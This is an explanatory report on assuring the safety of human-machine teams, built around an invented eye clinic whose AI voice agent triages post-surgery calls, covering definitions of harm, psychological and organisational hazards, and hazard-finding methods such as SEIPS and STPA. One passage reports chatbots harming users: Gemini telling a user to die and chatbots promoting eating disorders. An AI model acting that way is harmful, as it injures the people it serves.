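# Safety risks of human-machine teaming beyond physical harm: psychological, organisational and societal hazards

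## Human-machine teams and what safety assurance does

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other to do a shared task. A radiologist who reads scans with software that marks suspicious areas works in such a team, and so do call-centre staff who take over when an automated agent gets stuck. Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable in its setting. It developed in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where machinery failures could kill. But a human-machine team can also do harm without physically injuring anyone. People may stop checking the machine, lose track of what is happening, or forget how to do the work themselves. Some are blamed for decisions they had no real chance to change. Safety specialists have less experience with assuring against these harms, and they disagree about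 how many of them assurance should cover.

The literature has several names for nearly the same arrangement, including "human-AI team" and "human-autonomy team". *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, compares ten such terms. It places teaming between plain interaction and autonomous systems. In plain interaction, a person makes the decisions through an interface and the machine has little autonomy. Autonomous systems run with little human involvement. Teaming involves close collaboration with a machine of low to medium autonomy.

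The machine in a human-machine team takes on part of the job, as a colleague does, whereas a tool does nothing until someone uses it. A colleague can also give reasons for what they did and is accountable for their mistakes. The machine cannot be held accountable for its part of the job.

### Tool or teammate

People have long disagreed about whether to call such a machine a "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks we should not. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, he expected future technologies to be "supertools and active appliances" rather than partners or collaborators. His main reason is that people, not machines, are responsible for the result, so people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the competing views, also reports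 his objection that the teammate metaphor pushes designers to imitate human abilities when they should be exploiting what computers do differently.

Critics in the same review reply that Shneiderman conflates a "teammate of humans" with a "human teammate". A machine does not have to be as capable as a person to cooperate with people on a problem that neither side could solve alone. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, goes further, arguing that designing an AI system to work well as a teammate makes it more human-centred because designers can draw on three decades of research into what good teammates do. Bruni et al., who build such systems, found the whole debate "quite sterile" and proposed the term "sidekick" instead.

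In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed what researchers had studied as human-AI teams. They searched three databases, narrowed 552 records to 53 experimental papers containing 54 studies, and coded each study with a scheme that psychologists had developed for all-human teams. The scheme covers how members' work fits together, whether they could swap roles, who leads and how information flows. Five types of team had at least three studies each.

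| Type of team | Members | How the work interlocks | Roles | Leadership | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | One person, one AI | In turn | Different | One member | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | All at once | Different | Shared | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Different | One member | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Same | Shared | 4 |
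| Group equanimity | Three or more | All at once | Same | Shared | 3 |

The other twelve studies fitted none of these types. In the largest type, the AI Assistant team, the person could do the whole task alone and is the only one who makes the final decision, so Hughes and Habli find it hard to say what makes the AI more than a tool. If a team had to include an AI that has its own capabilities and that people perceive as a teammate, 25 of the 54 studies (46%) would no longer qualify.

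These counts describe published research, not workplaces. Hughes and Habli searched only for the phrase "human-AI team", one author did the coding, and many of the experiments used video games. Their practical warning still holds that a finding about shared leadership between a player and an AI in a football-like car game is unlikely to apply to a clinician who accepts or rejects a recommendation. Anyone who cites laboratory evidence to support claims about a real team has to check that the two teams work in similar ways.

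*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) treats the sense of being in a team with an AI as a subjective state that a questionnaire can measure. But people who use the same AI may differ in whether they see it as a teammate. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues interviewed 17 users of an AI agent that a large technology company had placed in the chats and documents of more than 20 teams. One user said that teammates are human and the agent was not. Another user's team had given it a name and female pronouns. The researchers sought out people with differing attitudes, so the interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each opinion is.

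Assessors can set the boundary of a safety assessment by whether people depend on a machine, but not by whether they call it a teammate, because that label varies from user to user. If a nurse bases a decision on a machine's report, a fault in the report can affect the patient, whatever the nurse calls the machine. The label still deserves some attention because it can change how people behave. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical plant whose staff treat an AI maintenance system as a member of the team. The system joins the meeting and justifies its warnings, and oversight of the machine becomes a discussion with it.

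### Three ways to divide the work

In some teams the machine only advises. In one of the experiments in Hughes and Habli's collection, facial-recognition software recommends whether to admit a visitor to a restricted building. A person compares the face with the record, accepts or rejects the recommendation, and grants or denies entry. Because nothing happens until the person acts, safety depends on whether they actually compare the face with the record or just follow the recommendation.

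In other teams, the machine acts and people supervise it. In a simulated hospital case from the same collection, four clinicians diagnosed a patient and chose the treatment while an AI system suggested diagnoses and automatically ventilated the patient. The ventilation continued unless somebody intervened, so the clinicians had to notice trouble in time. Supervisors can also be blamed when the machine fails. In a fatal accident in 2018, an Uber self-driving test car failed to identify a person with a bicycle and did not brake (Fortune, 2025). Five years later, the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system, pleaded guilty to an endangerment charge.

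A machine may also do the work until it reaches its limits and then hand control back. Hughes and Habli describe a moon-landing game in which a player and an AI system both steered the craft. The AI system calculated the initial path, displayed how confident it was, and could ask for help. The player also had to complete a memory test during the game. A player asked for help in such a setting may be concentrating on something else, and has to work out the state of the craft before doing anything useful. Drivers face the same difficulty when a car that has been steering itself asks them to take over.

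### The running example

The clinic in this example and its figures are invented. It performs cataract surgery, which replaces the clouded lens of the eye with an artificial one. After the operation, an AI voice agent phones each patient and asks about pain, redness and changes in vision. It either marks the call "no concern" or passes it to a nurse, and it writes a summary of the conversation, which nurses review. Of the 400 calls it makes each week, it passes on 80 and marks 320 "no concern".

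All three ways of dividing the work occur here. The summary is advice. A "no concern" mark is closer to action under supervision, because the patient hears nothing more unless a nurse objects. Passing on a call hands the work back to a person. On Hughes and Habli's scheme, the tasks are interdependent and done in turn, the roles differ and the nurses lead. This puts the clinic close to the AI Assistant type, which a strict definition of teaming would exclude as mere tool use. Excluding it would be a mistake for safety purposes because, although the nurses could in principle make every call themselves, once they have stopped doing so, almost everything they know about those 320 patients' recovery comes from the agent.

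### What safety assurance does

In safety assurance, harm is a bad outcome for someone or something, such as injury, distress, loss or damage. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. For example, over-reliance means accepting a machine's output more often than its accuracy on the case warrants. It is a hazard because it can lead to harm such as an eye infection that a nurse misses. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. An acceptable risk is one that the people exposed to it, and those who answer for the system, have good reason to tolerate given what they gain. An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it.

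Acceptability is the least technical of these ideas. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and insists on asking who finds the risk acceptable and given what other considerations. A clinic manager might gladly accept a slightly higher chance of a missed complication to save a lot of nurses' time, but the patient with the complication gets little of that benefit. Habli therefore wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. He also warns against treating a risk estimate as a discovered fact, since it depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as how people will use the system in practice.

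Safety assurance starts with a description of the system and its setting, which assessors then examine for hazards. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), assessors should first try to eliminate each hazard and, where they cannot, make the harm less likely or less severe. The invented clinic could have a nurse ring every patient who has sight in only one eye, which removes the agent from the calls where a mistake would do the most harm. For other patients, it could make the agent transfer any call in which the patient mentions pain. Some risk will remain, and the risk owner, the person or body with the duty to manage it, decides whether to accept this residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

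The assurance case records the reasoning. Engineers concerned with physical danger usually call it a safety case, and Feakins and colleagues trace its formal introduction in the United Kingdom to the nuclear industry in 1965. Work on it should begin early in development and continue until the system is retired. A clinic that started writing only after buying the agent would find some of the best remedies, such as dividing the calls differently, already expensive. Feakins and colleagues also describe how a badly prepared case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

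An assurance case needs evidence about the whole team, and a test of the agent's accuracy covers only the agent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of the week's 400 patients have a problem a nurse should hear about. The agent passes on nine of them, along with 71 patients who turn out to be fine, and marks the tenth "no concern". It has sorted 328 of the 400 calls correctly, or 82%, and caught nine of the ten problems. The clinic can't learn from either figure what happens to the tenth patient, which depends on whether the summary mentions the symptom and whether a nurse reads it with care. The nurse has 320 "no concern" summaries to review, which takes nearly eleven hours at two minutes each. If nurses at one clinic read closely and those at another approve summaries in batches, the agent will have the same accuracy at both, but the tenth patient may get treatment at only one.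 *Human-AI Teaming*, Quandt's commentary on the National Academies report, takes from the report the general point that good performance by each member does not entail good performance by the team. Improving the agent could even make the review worse, if nurses who rarely find mistakes stop looking for them.

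## Which harms safety assurance should cover

Any safety engineer will call it a harm if a patient loses their sight to an infection because a nurse skimmed a summary. Engineers are less likely to agree that it is a harm if a nurse burns out, the phone call frightens a patient, or a clinic no longer employs anyone who can assess an eye by asking questions. Before looking for hazards, an assessor has to decide which of these an assurance case must cover, because a condition counts as a hazard only if it can lead to something that counts as harm.

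### What standards count as harm

The usual starting point is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which is written for people who draft safety standards. It counts "injury or damage to the health of people" as harm, along with any damage to property or the environment. The definition uses neither "physical" nor "psychological", and a note on scope allows for long-term health consequences.

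The previous edition, from 1999, did contain "physical". Its definition began "physical injury or damage to the health of people", and Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, keeps that wording. The wording was ambiguous because "physical" might apply only to "injury" and not to "damage to the health of people". A second Electropedia entry, from a 2010 IEC guide, is narrower and covers only physical injury or damage to persons, property and livestock.

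*Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (Martinetti et al., 2021) gives two reasons why the working group dropped the adjective "physical" before "injury". The word "injury" already meant physical damage, and the group wanted a reading broad enough to include "unreasonable psychological stress". Together, these reasons imply that psychological harm counts as damage to health rather than as injury. "Unreasonable" also suggests that the group did not mean to include ordinary stress at work.

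ISO 14971:2019, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, uses the newer wording, and the trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2021) called the change subtle but very important. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, is harder to classify because its 2010 edition came out before the guide changed. Fearnley and Habli (*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) describe the tradition behind it as concerned with human health, property and the environment, and they include severe psychological injury under health. They name trauma and burnout, but the only example they work through is traumatic brain injury, which is physical.

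Fraunhofer's *Harm*, a wiki page that collects definitions, includes one from a US Department of Defense publication, which defines a hazard as a condition that could cause injury, illness, death, loss of equipment or "mission degradation". By this definition, a unit that can no longer do its job has suffered a relevant loss, even if nobody is hurt. Guide 51 has no equivalent that would cover a clinic that can no longer treat patients.

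Under the 2014 wording, an assessor can count a nurse's depression or burnout as harm without stretching the definition. A patient's passing irritation is harder to call damage to health. A nurse's lost skill is not damage to health, property or the environment, so an assessor can include it only as a hazard. These classifications could change, because the guide ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society" and ISO/IEC have had it under periodical review since October 2024.

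### Two reasons to look beyond injury

People who want safety assurance to cover more than injury have two different reasons, which they often conflate. One is that a non-physical condition can later cause a physical accident. For example, a pilot facing a crowded cockpit display may react too slowly, and someone who is nervous beside a robot may become tired or inattentive and move into its path. Accepting this reason doesn't require a new definition of harm, because Guide 51 already defines a hazard as any potential source of harm.

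Martinetti and colleagues found that the main standards for industrial and collaborative robots still concentrate on preventing collisions, through measures such as safe distances and limits on speed and force. They seldom deal with the state of mind of the person next to the robot.

The other reason is that some non-physical harms matter even if no accident follows. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) criticises safety researchers for studying overload and fatigue mainly for their effect on physical safety, and argues that the profession should prevent such harms in their own right. The difference affects what an assessor does. Suppose the clinic's nurses are exhausted and the clinic asks a second nurse to check every summary. If exhaustion matters only because it causes missed infections, the second check may reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and the assessor can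 move on even though the first nurse is as exhausted as before.

Four conditions that commonly arise in human-machine teams divide as follows.

| Condition | How it could injure a patient at the clinic | Is it also a harm in itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | A nurse accepts a wrong "no concern" mark | No: agreeing too often does not hurt the nurse |
| Lost situational awareness | A nurse takes over a call without knowing what the patient has already reported | No |
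| Deskilling | The agent fails for a week and nurses who ring patients ask the wrong questions | Yes, for the nurse's career and for the clinic |
| Distress | An exhausted nurse misreads a summary | Yes |

Even an assessor who accepts only physical harm has to look for the hazards in the first two rows, because over-reliance and lost awareness can both lead to physical injury. The dispute is about the last column, where deskilling is hard to classify. It can damage someone's prospects without causing any suffering at the time, and the person may not notice the loss until they need the skill.

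Martinetti and colleagues sort the same conditions differently, into several dimensions of safety: interaction (physical and social), psychosocial, cyber, temporal and societal. Deskilling appears in two of them. Under social interaction, isolation at work leads to over-reliance and lost skills, which in turn lower job satisfaction. Under the societal dimension, workers gradually lose essential skills, and the loss becomes apparent when the employer withdraws a product or process. The dimensions are a useful reminder of where to look but a poor way to count risks, since one nurse's lost skill could be counted twice.

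### The argument for stopping at psychological harm

Fearnley and colleagues argue that safety assurance should cover psychological harm as well as physical harm, but not systemic harm, by which they mean widespread damage to communities and social structures, such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. Their position falls between the traditional focus on physical harm alone and the widest definitions.

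Fearnley and colleagues argue that safety assurance should cover psychological harm. Older systems followed fixed rules within one domain, so the damage they could do was mostly physical. AI systems that hold conversations can hurt people in other ways. In one case they cite, Google's Gemini chatbot responded to a factual question about US households with abuse and told the user to die. In tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts on the subject.

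These harms affect people who use chatbots rather than people who share a job with a machine. The nearest example to a human-machine team is Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical consultations by phone in Britain's National Health Service. Kaas and colleagues, quoted by Fearnley and colleagues, warned that clinicians could burn out sooner if Dora took the easy cases and left them the difficult ones. Other research links burnout among healthcare workers to worse patient care, so patients could be harmed too. But the warning about Dora was a prediction, and nobody had measured burnout among the clinicians who worked with it.

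The invented clinic shows how the mechanism might work. Ten of its 400 weekly patients have a problem, so a nurse who made every call would find a problem in one call out of 40. The agent passes on 80 calls, and nine of them, or about one in nine, involve a problem. Hard calls are now a larger share of the nurses' work, though their number has not risen. If the clinic uses the time it saves to cut the number of nurses, those who remain will each have more hard calls, with fewer easy ones in between.

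The argument also depends on engineers being able to assess psychological harm. Fearnley and colleagues point to better mental health data and to established questionnaires for measuring distress. Safety engineers learned to assess environmental damage with help from specialists, and Fearnley and colleagues expect mental health professionals to help in the same way. They illustrate the idea with a bow-tie diagram, which shows the causes of an unwanted event on one side and its consequences on the other.

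They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. The threshold is deliberately low, so it includes even brief frustration, sadness, anger or alienation, as well as the start or worsening of a mental illness. They argue that a threshold set at medical diagnosis would not reflect what people actually experience when they use these systems.

Fearnley and colleagues consider a system unsafe only if its risk of harm is unacceptable. This is their answer to the possible objection that every system frustrates somebody, so no system would ever be safe. If the clinic's agent mildly annoys one patient in twenty by asking the same question twice, the annoyance goes on the list as a low-severity harm, and the clinic may reasonably accept it. The answer works, but it moves most of the difficulty into judging what is acceptable, because somebody still has to decide how much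 annoyance is as bad as one case of burnout.

### What the law adds

Lawmakers have already recognised psychological harm alongside physical harm. Section 234 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and the Act requires online services to manage the risks of harmful content. Under the Act, a person also commits an offence if they send a message they know to be false, intending to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm", unless they have a reasonable excuse. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act also covered both kinds of harm in its provisions on systems that distort people's behaviour.

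Fearnley and colleagues treat the Act as a precedent. Lawmakers faced a new digital technology, found that its worst effects were often psychological, and widened the law to match. The comparison supports their general point that a safety law can cover both physical and psychological harm, but it helps less with the details. They concede that many such laws do not define psychological harm, and the word "non-trivial" in the offence sets a higher bar than their own definition. The Act also concerns online services and their users, so workplace law on psychological health fits the clinic's nurses more closely.

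### The argument against systemic harm

Fearnley and colleagues give two reasons for leaving systemic harm out. The first is that no established technique gives an engineer a defensible estimate of how much one system contributes to, say, declining trust in elections. Systemic harms are indirect, develop over years and depend on political decisions, culture and the economy, so testing a model's outputs will not reveal them.

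The second reason is that if safety covers every social problem, safety engineers become responsible for matters in which they have no special knowledge or authority. John Tasioulas, who directs an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to putting the US agency for workplace safety in charge of preventing workplace discrimination as well.

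The argument from methods is weaker than it seems, partly because it holds only until somebody develops the missing methods. Systemic harm differs from other harms in how little of it the people responsible for a system can observe or change. The clinic can alter its rota next week, but it has no such control over national politics. Slowness does not set systemic harm apart, because burnout and some bodily injuries are slow too. Martinetti and colleagues mention wearable walking aids that may cause muscle problems only after long use. Outside influence does not set it apart either, since a nurse's burnout depends on staffing levels and budgets as well as on the agent.

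The argument from mandate is stronger, because it would still hold if methods improved. But it is about who should do the work, and does not show that the work can be left undone. Fearnley and colleagues accept this, and assign social, moral, cultural, political and economic harms to "ethical AI", a larger undertaking that includes safe AI.

The proposal by Fearnley and colleagues does not clearly cover organisational harm, which matters particularly for human-machine teams. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), a speaker named Behrend described a study in which colleagues became worse at collaborating after they brought the voice assistant Alexa into their work. This damaged the team without affecting society at large, and it need not have distressed anyone. Such harm is neither psychological nor systemic in the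 sense Fearnley and colleagues use. But their reasons for excluding systemic harm do not apply to it, because an employer can observe whether a team still works well together and has the authority to act. On that reasoning, organisational harm should be in scope.

### Wider definitions

Others think safety assurance should cover harms to society as well as to individuals. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote in Science in 2023 that digital technologies, left unchecked, serve power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. They concluded, in a passage that Fearnley and Habli quote, that "making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too".

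If a technology damages democracy, somebody ought to prevent it, but evidence of the damage doesn't establish that safety assurance is the right means. The best argument for including such harms in safety assurance is practical. Fearnley and Habli observe that a field's boundaries affect which risks get priority, where funding goes and what regulators pursue. A harm outside those boundaries may therefore get less attention.

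*Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains*, a policy brief by Assaad from the Australian National University, gives a second practical reason. The law requires safety assurance for safety-critical systems but does not yet require assurance that they are trustworthy in a broader sense, which weakens the incentive to provide it. As a result, concerns that are not counted as safety may never get the evidence that safety concerns get.

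Assaad's brief defines safety as "freedom from harm or unintended outcomes". It counts any experience with a negative impact as harm, including physical, psychological, social, cultural, economic and political impacts, as well as effects on a person's autonomy. Taken literally, this is much stricter than the test Fearnley and colleagues propose, which also counts minor distress as harm but allows for acceptable risk. Assaad's definition does not mention acceptability, so the clinic's agent would be unsafe if it annoyed a single patient, which few people can have meant. The brief summarises what participants from defence, industry and universities said at a workshop in June 2024, so it is good evidence that practitioners want a broader view but weak evidence for this exact wording.

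The brief also treats trust as part of safety. It defines trust as confidence in a system's reliability when people use it as intended, following *Ethics and Safety of Human-Machine Teaming* (Assaad and Boshuijzen-van Burken, 2023). Too much trust can lead to over-reliance, because people may fail to notice the system's errors. An assessment should cover this risk however narrowly it defines harm.

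Martinetti and colleagues' list is broad in a different way, because its societal dimension includes workers' fear of replacement, insecure and badly paid work, and eventual strain on the welfare system. They write for policymakers and standards writers, who can act on these problems. An assessor responsible for a single robot can do little about the welfare system, so a list that suits a legislator may be unusable in an assurance case.

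Habli, who co-authored both papers led by Fearnley, takes a more flexible position in his own paper. He treats physical and psychological harm as the core, but says assessors should also consider wider harms systematically and bring them into safety assurance "where causally relevant". He gives the example of a safety measure that would unjustly restrict people's freedom or worsen existing inequalities.

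The clinic illustrates what causal relevance might mean. Suppose the agent misunderstands patients with certain accents and wrongly marks more of their calls "no concern". Many people would call this discrimination, which is a systemic harm under Fearnley and colleagues' definition. But particular patients would also be at greater risk of losing their sight. A safety assessor should not need a theory of social justice to investigate that risk, which an average error rate for all 400 patients could hide. Habli's rule handles this case well, but it is less helpful when the causal chain is long, because he does not say how strong the connection has to be.

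### What a wider word gains and costs

Fearnley and Habli describe how the meaning of safety has changed, without taking sides on whether it should be wider. They use the idea of concept creep, which the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 to describe the gradual widening of words to do with harm. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant deliberate and repeated aggression by one child against a weaker one. The word later came to cover milder acts, such as unintended or one-off ones (vertical creep), and new settings, such as offices and the internet (horizontal creep).

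Fearnley and Habli think safety has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice and the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They think it has also expanded vertically, from severe psychological injury down to everyday mental and emotional wellbeing.

This account does not quite match the one in *Risk of What?*, which Fearnley and Habli wrote with others in the same year. *Risk of What?* says that safety has traditionally meant freedom from physical harm, with psychological effects at the edges, so counting psychological harm adds a new kind of harm. In the paper on concept creep, safety already covered serious psychological injury, and only the threshold has dropped. The difference matters to anyone defending a budget, because if the concept creep paper is right, the clinic's burnt-out nurse was always a safety matter and only the irritated patient is new. Guide 51's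 change of wording suggests a position between the two, in which psychological harm could arguably have been counted for a long time but was rarely assessed.

Fearnley and Habli see two main benefits in giving "safe" a wider meaning. First, assessors look at how different risks interact rather than at the technology alone. Second, because the meaning of "safe" is no longer obvious, whoever writes an assurance case has to state which harms it covers, who bears them and what the organisation traded off. The clinic, for example, would have to state that saving nurses' time may leave patients with slightly slower treatment and nurses with harder decisions.

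Defining "safety" broadly also has drawbacks. Researchers who use the word for different subjects argue over priorities and over whose methods count. Haslam's critics and followers worry that stretching a word for harm trivialises the worst cases, and an assurance case could do the same by listing a missed infection among many complaints about the agent's tone of voice. Fearnley and Habli also warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. A looser definition makes this easier. They advise researchers, practitioners and policymakers to state which meaning they are using, which takes little effort and would prevent some of these arguments.

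### The clinic under each definition

The table shows how the main positions would treat five harms at the clinic. "As a cause" means the assessor would examine the condition only because it might lead to a harm that the position recognises.

| Harm | Physical harm only | Fearnley and colleagues | Habli | Assaad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient loses sight after a missed infection | Included | Included | Included | Included |
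| A nurse burns out | As a cause | Included | Included | Included |
| A call briefly upsets a patient | Left out | Included, as minor | Included if it damages psychological health | Included |
| The clinic's nurses lose the skill of phone assessment | As a cause | As a cause | Where causally relevant | Included |
| New nurses nationally never learn that skill | Left out | Left out | Where causally relevant | Included |

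Martinetti and colleagues would also include the last two rows, under their societal dimension. Lazar and Nelson's concern with rights and justice would apply mostly to how the agent treats different groups of patients, as in the accent example.

Someone still has to manage the harms that a definition leaves out. If the assurance case covers only physical harm, the clinic is responsible for burnout as an employer, probably through its personnel manager. The way the agent divides the calls makes the work harder, but that manager may have no say in it. Upset patients are left to whoever handles complaints, who hears only from those who complain. In both cases, the people who could change the agent's design might never learn of the problem.

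Fearnley and colleagues would bring both of those harms back into scope. Under their definition, the nurses' loss of skill counts only if it might injure a patient or distress someone. A clinic with a good backup service could show that neither was likely and do nothing more, even though it would have lost something it might want later, such as the ability to change supplier or end the contract. The head of nursing is the natural person to take responsibility for this, and could have each nurse make a few routine calls every week. That would take little effort, but somebody needs a reason to ask for it.

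No single clinic can take responsibility for the effect on nurses nationally. Professional bodies and the organisations that train nurses are better placed to do so, and the clinic's part might be to tell them how many routine calls its trainees still make. Under Assaad's definition, the clinic's risk owner would have to answer for the national effect as well. That person could not measure or prevent it, so they could only write a statement of good intentions, which would be a start towards paper safety.

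A reasonable scope for the clinic therefore includes physical, psychological and organisational harm, and treats over-reliance and lost awareness as hazards that lead to these harms. Wider effects belong in the safety case when they change the risk to particular people, as the misunderstood accents do. For anything else the clinic leaves out, the safety case should name an owner, such as the head of nursing for the loss of phone skills, and the clinic should check that the owner has agreed.

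## Finding the hazards before deployment

After deciding what counts as harm, the clinic has to find out what could cause it, preferably before the agent phones its first patient. Many hazards will come from how nurses, patients and managers behave once the agent is in use, and no supplier's manual lists these. The clinic therefore has to describe the work, list what might go wrong, and trace how each problem could arise.

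### Describing the work

Assurance teams often skip describing the wider work system. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviews 22 projects from a University of York programme on the safety of AI and robots, in settings from hospitals to quarries. Only one had used a method for understanding the wider work system. That project, ASSIST, prepared an AI platform, already on trial in Copenhagen, for use by the Welsh Ambulance Service. Its researchers carried out observations and interviews, then organised their findings using SEIPS (Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety), a model with six elements: people, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, the physical environment and the external environment.

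How the elements affect one another matters more than the elements themselves. At the clinic, the written procedure might require a nurse to review every summary on the day of the call. Somebody who spends an afternoon there might see that the nurse reads the summaries at the reception desk, between arriving patients, and leaves most of them until Friday. The task, the room and the rota together create a hazard that doesn't appear in the procedure.

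Preston and colleagues think several other projects would have benefited from the same kind of study. One, on robots that help fruit pickers, gave each hazard a severity score, but they could not tell whether its researchers had considered the whole farm. However, Preston and colleagues judged the projects afterwards and do not name a hazard that any of the other 21 missed, so the effect of leaving out such a study is unknown.

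The description should include people who never touch the machine. *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, covers third parties who share a space with a robot as well as its operators. ASSIST drew up a "people map" of everyone with a stake in the system. The clinic's map would include the nurses and patients, but also the daughter who answers her father's phone and translates for him, the trainee who would once have learned by making these calls, and the hospital emergency department that sees patients whose eyes get worse over the weekend.

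Some of these people know things that a system's owners do not. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a program used in a Dutch city that applies the rules of welfare law to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for benefits. Eight people mapped the system for the study: municipal staff, members of civil society organisations, and ombudsmen, who mediate between citizens and the city. Their maps included possible hazards that were missing from the city's public register of algorithms, such as wrongly refused benefits, a decline in the system's performance and citizens' inability to contest a bad decision.

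A public register sets a low standard, since its purpose is to inform citizens. The study also lists municipal staff who govern algorithms or manage the tool, but no caseworkers, and ombudsmen and civil society groups stood in for claimants. Still, including ombudsmen was clever, because they have heard many complaints and can see what those have in common, while a claimant knows only one case. The clinic could invite its complaints officer and a local sight-loss charity for the same reason, as long as it also invites nurses and patients.

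### Collecting candidate hazards

Once it has the description, the clinic can start a long list of possible hazards. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) is a practical source of questions. It came out of the UK government's work on Assist, a generative AI tool for its communications staff. Government Communications uses "hidden" risks to mean unintended consequences that people overlook until they become a crisis. In one of the toolkit's invented examples, an organisation automates all the easy tasks of an employee called Marco. Those tasks had given him a rest from the hard ones, so he ends up tired and less productive. An employer that does not see the connection might keep automating.

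The team behind the toolkit read a random sample of early users' requests to Assist and asked how each use could backfire. They refined the results into six categories, using existing lists of AI risks and advice from many outsiders. The table gives one shortened question from each category, with an answer the clinic might write down.

| Category | A question to ask | What the clinic might write |
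|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | Will people have the time and knowledge to check the output? | Nurses approve summaries in batches on Fridays |
| Task-tool mismatch | Could people use the tool for something it does badly? | The manager extends the calls to patients with glaucoma |
| Perceptions, emotions and signalling | What does the roll-out suggest about how the organisation values its staff? | Nurses expect job cuts, and the best ones leave |
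| Workflow and organisational challenges | Could the tool take the easy tasks and leave too many hard ones? | Nurses deal with worrying calls all day |
| Ethics | Could the tool make existing inequalities worse? | The agent misunderstands patients with certain accents |
| Human connection and technological overreliance | Could people suffer from having less access to a person? | A patient who lives alone doesn't mention her pain to a machine |

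The process has five steps: form a mixed working group, collect risks, rank them, decide how to monitor and reduce them, and hold regular reviews. To collect risks for Assist, the team surveyed and interviewed users, looked at what they typed, and held workshops. The team advises others to write down every risk, including far-fetched ones, before judging any of them. This is sensible because a nurse whose colleagues dismiss her first suggestion as unlikely may not make a second.

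The Assist team identified over 100 hypothetical risks, then held workshops to rank them by expected likelihood and severity, and kept 33. It assigned an owner to each category and met for 45 minutes every fortnight to discuss what members had noticed. Over time it demoted some risks that had not materialised and added others that nobody had listed.

Most of this happened after a pilot had begun, since the team needed real users' requests to study. The clinic could similarly let the agent call twenty patients a week while nurses also call each of them. The clinic would learn how people use the agent before its mistakes could leave a patient without a nurse's attention.

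A second list helps to catch what the first leaves out. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed research from health care, journalism, education, management and defence, and sorted the risks of working with AI into six clusters:

- trust that doesn't match what the system can do
- mental burden
- unclear accountability
- loss of ability
- goals that conflict with human values
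- anxiety and stress about the technology

They also name 22 specific risks within these clusters, such as alert fatigue, in which people who get too many warnings start to ignore them.

Comparing the two lists is a quick way to find gaps. The government toolkit has no question about who will take the blame when something goes wrong, although the clinic's nurses would probably raise that first. It also has nothing on losing track of a situation before taking over from a machine, because Assist drafts text and never hands over a task partway through. Ahmed and colleagues' clusters include both problems but concentrate on the people who work with AI, so the patient who lives alone could easily go unmentioned. The toolkit's questions are better for starting a discussion with staff, and the 22 risks are better as a final check.

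Ahmed and colleagues also arrange the risks by stage: dividing tasks, working together, giving feedback, and long-term adoption. They argue that a failure at one stage causes others later. For example, checking too much output tires people, tired people accept the output unchecked, and people who no longer check lose the ability to do so. They admit that nobody has tested most of these chains, but the idea is still useful when the clinic proposes a remedy. If the clinic tries to prevent careless approval by having the agent explain every "no concern" mark in detail, the summaries get longer, the nurses skim them, and the hazard gets worse. The clinic should therefore check any proposed remedy against the same lists it used for the agent.

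### Tracing causes with STPA

"Nurses approve summaries in batches" is a useful entry on a list, but it doesn't explain why they would do this or what would stop them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working that out. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that STPA grew out of dissatisfaction with older methods, which split a system into parts and examine how each part might fail. But an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers intended.

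One example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was designed to shut down the engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. When the legs unfolded in the air, their sensors gave a false touchdown signal, as such sensors normally do, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software both behaved as designed, but the software requirements had left out the false signal.

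Thomas (2024) uses the same crash to explain the control loop, the basic unit of STPA. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, takes actions that affect a process. It uses feedback to form a picture of the process's state, and chooses its next action based on that picture. The lander's software gave a command that would have been right on the ground, because its picture of the lander's state was wrong.

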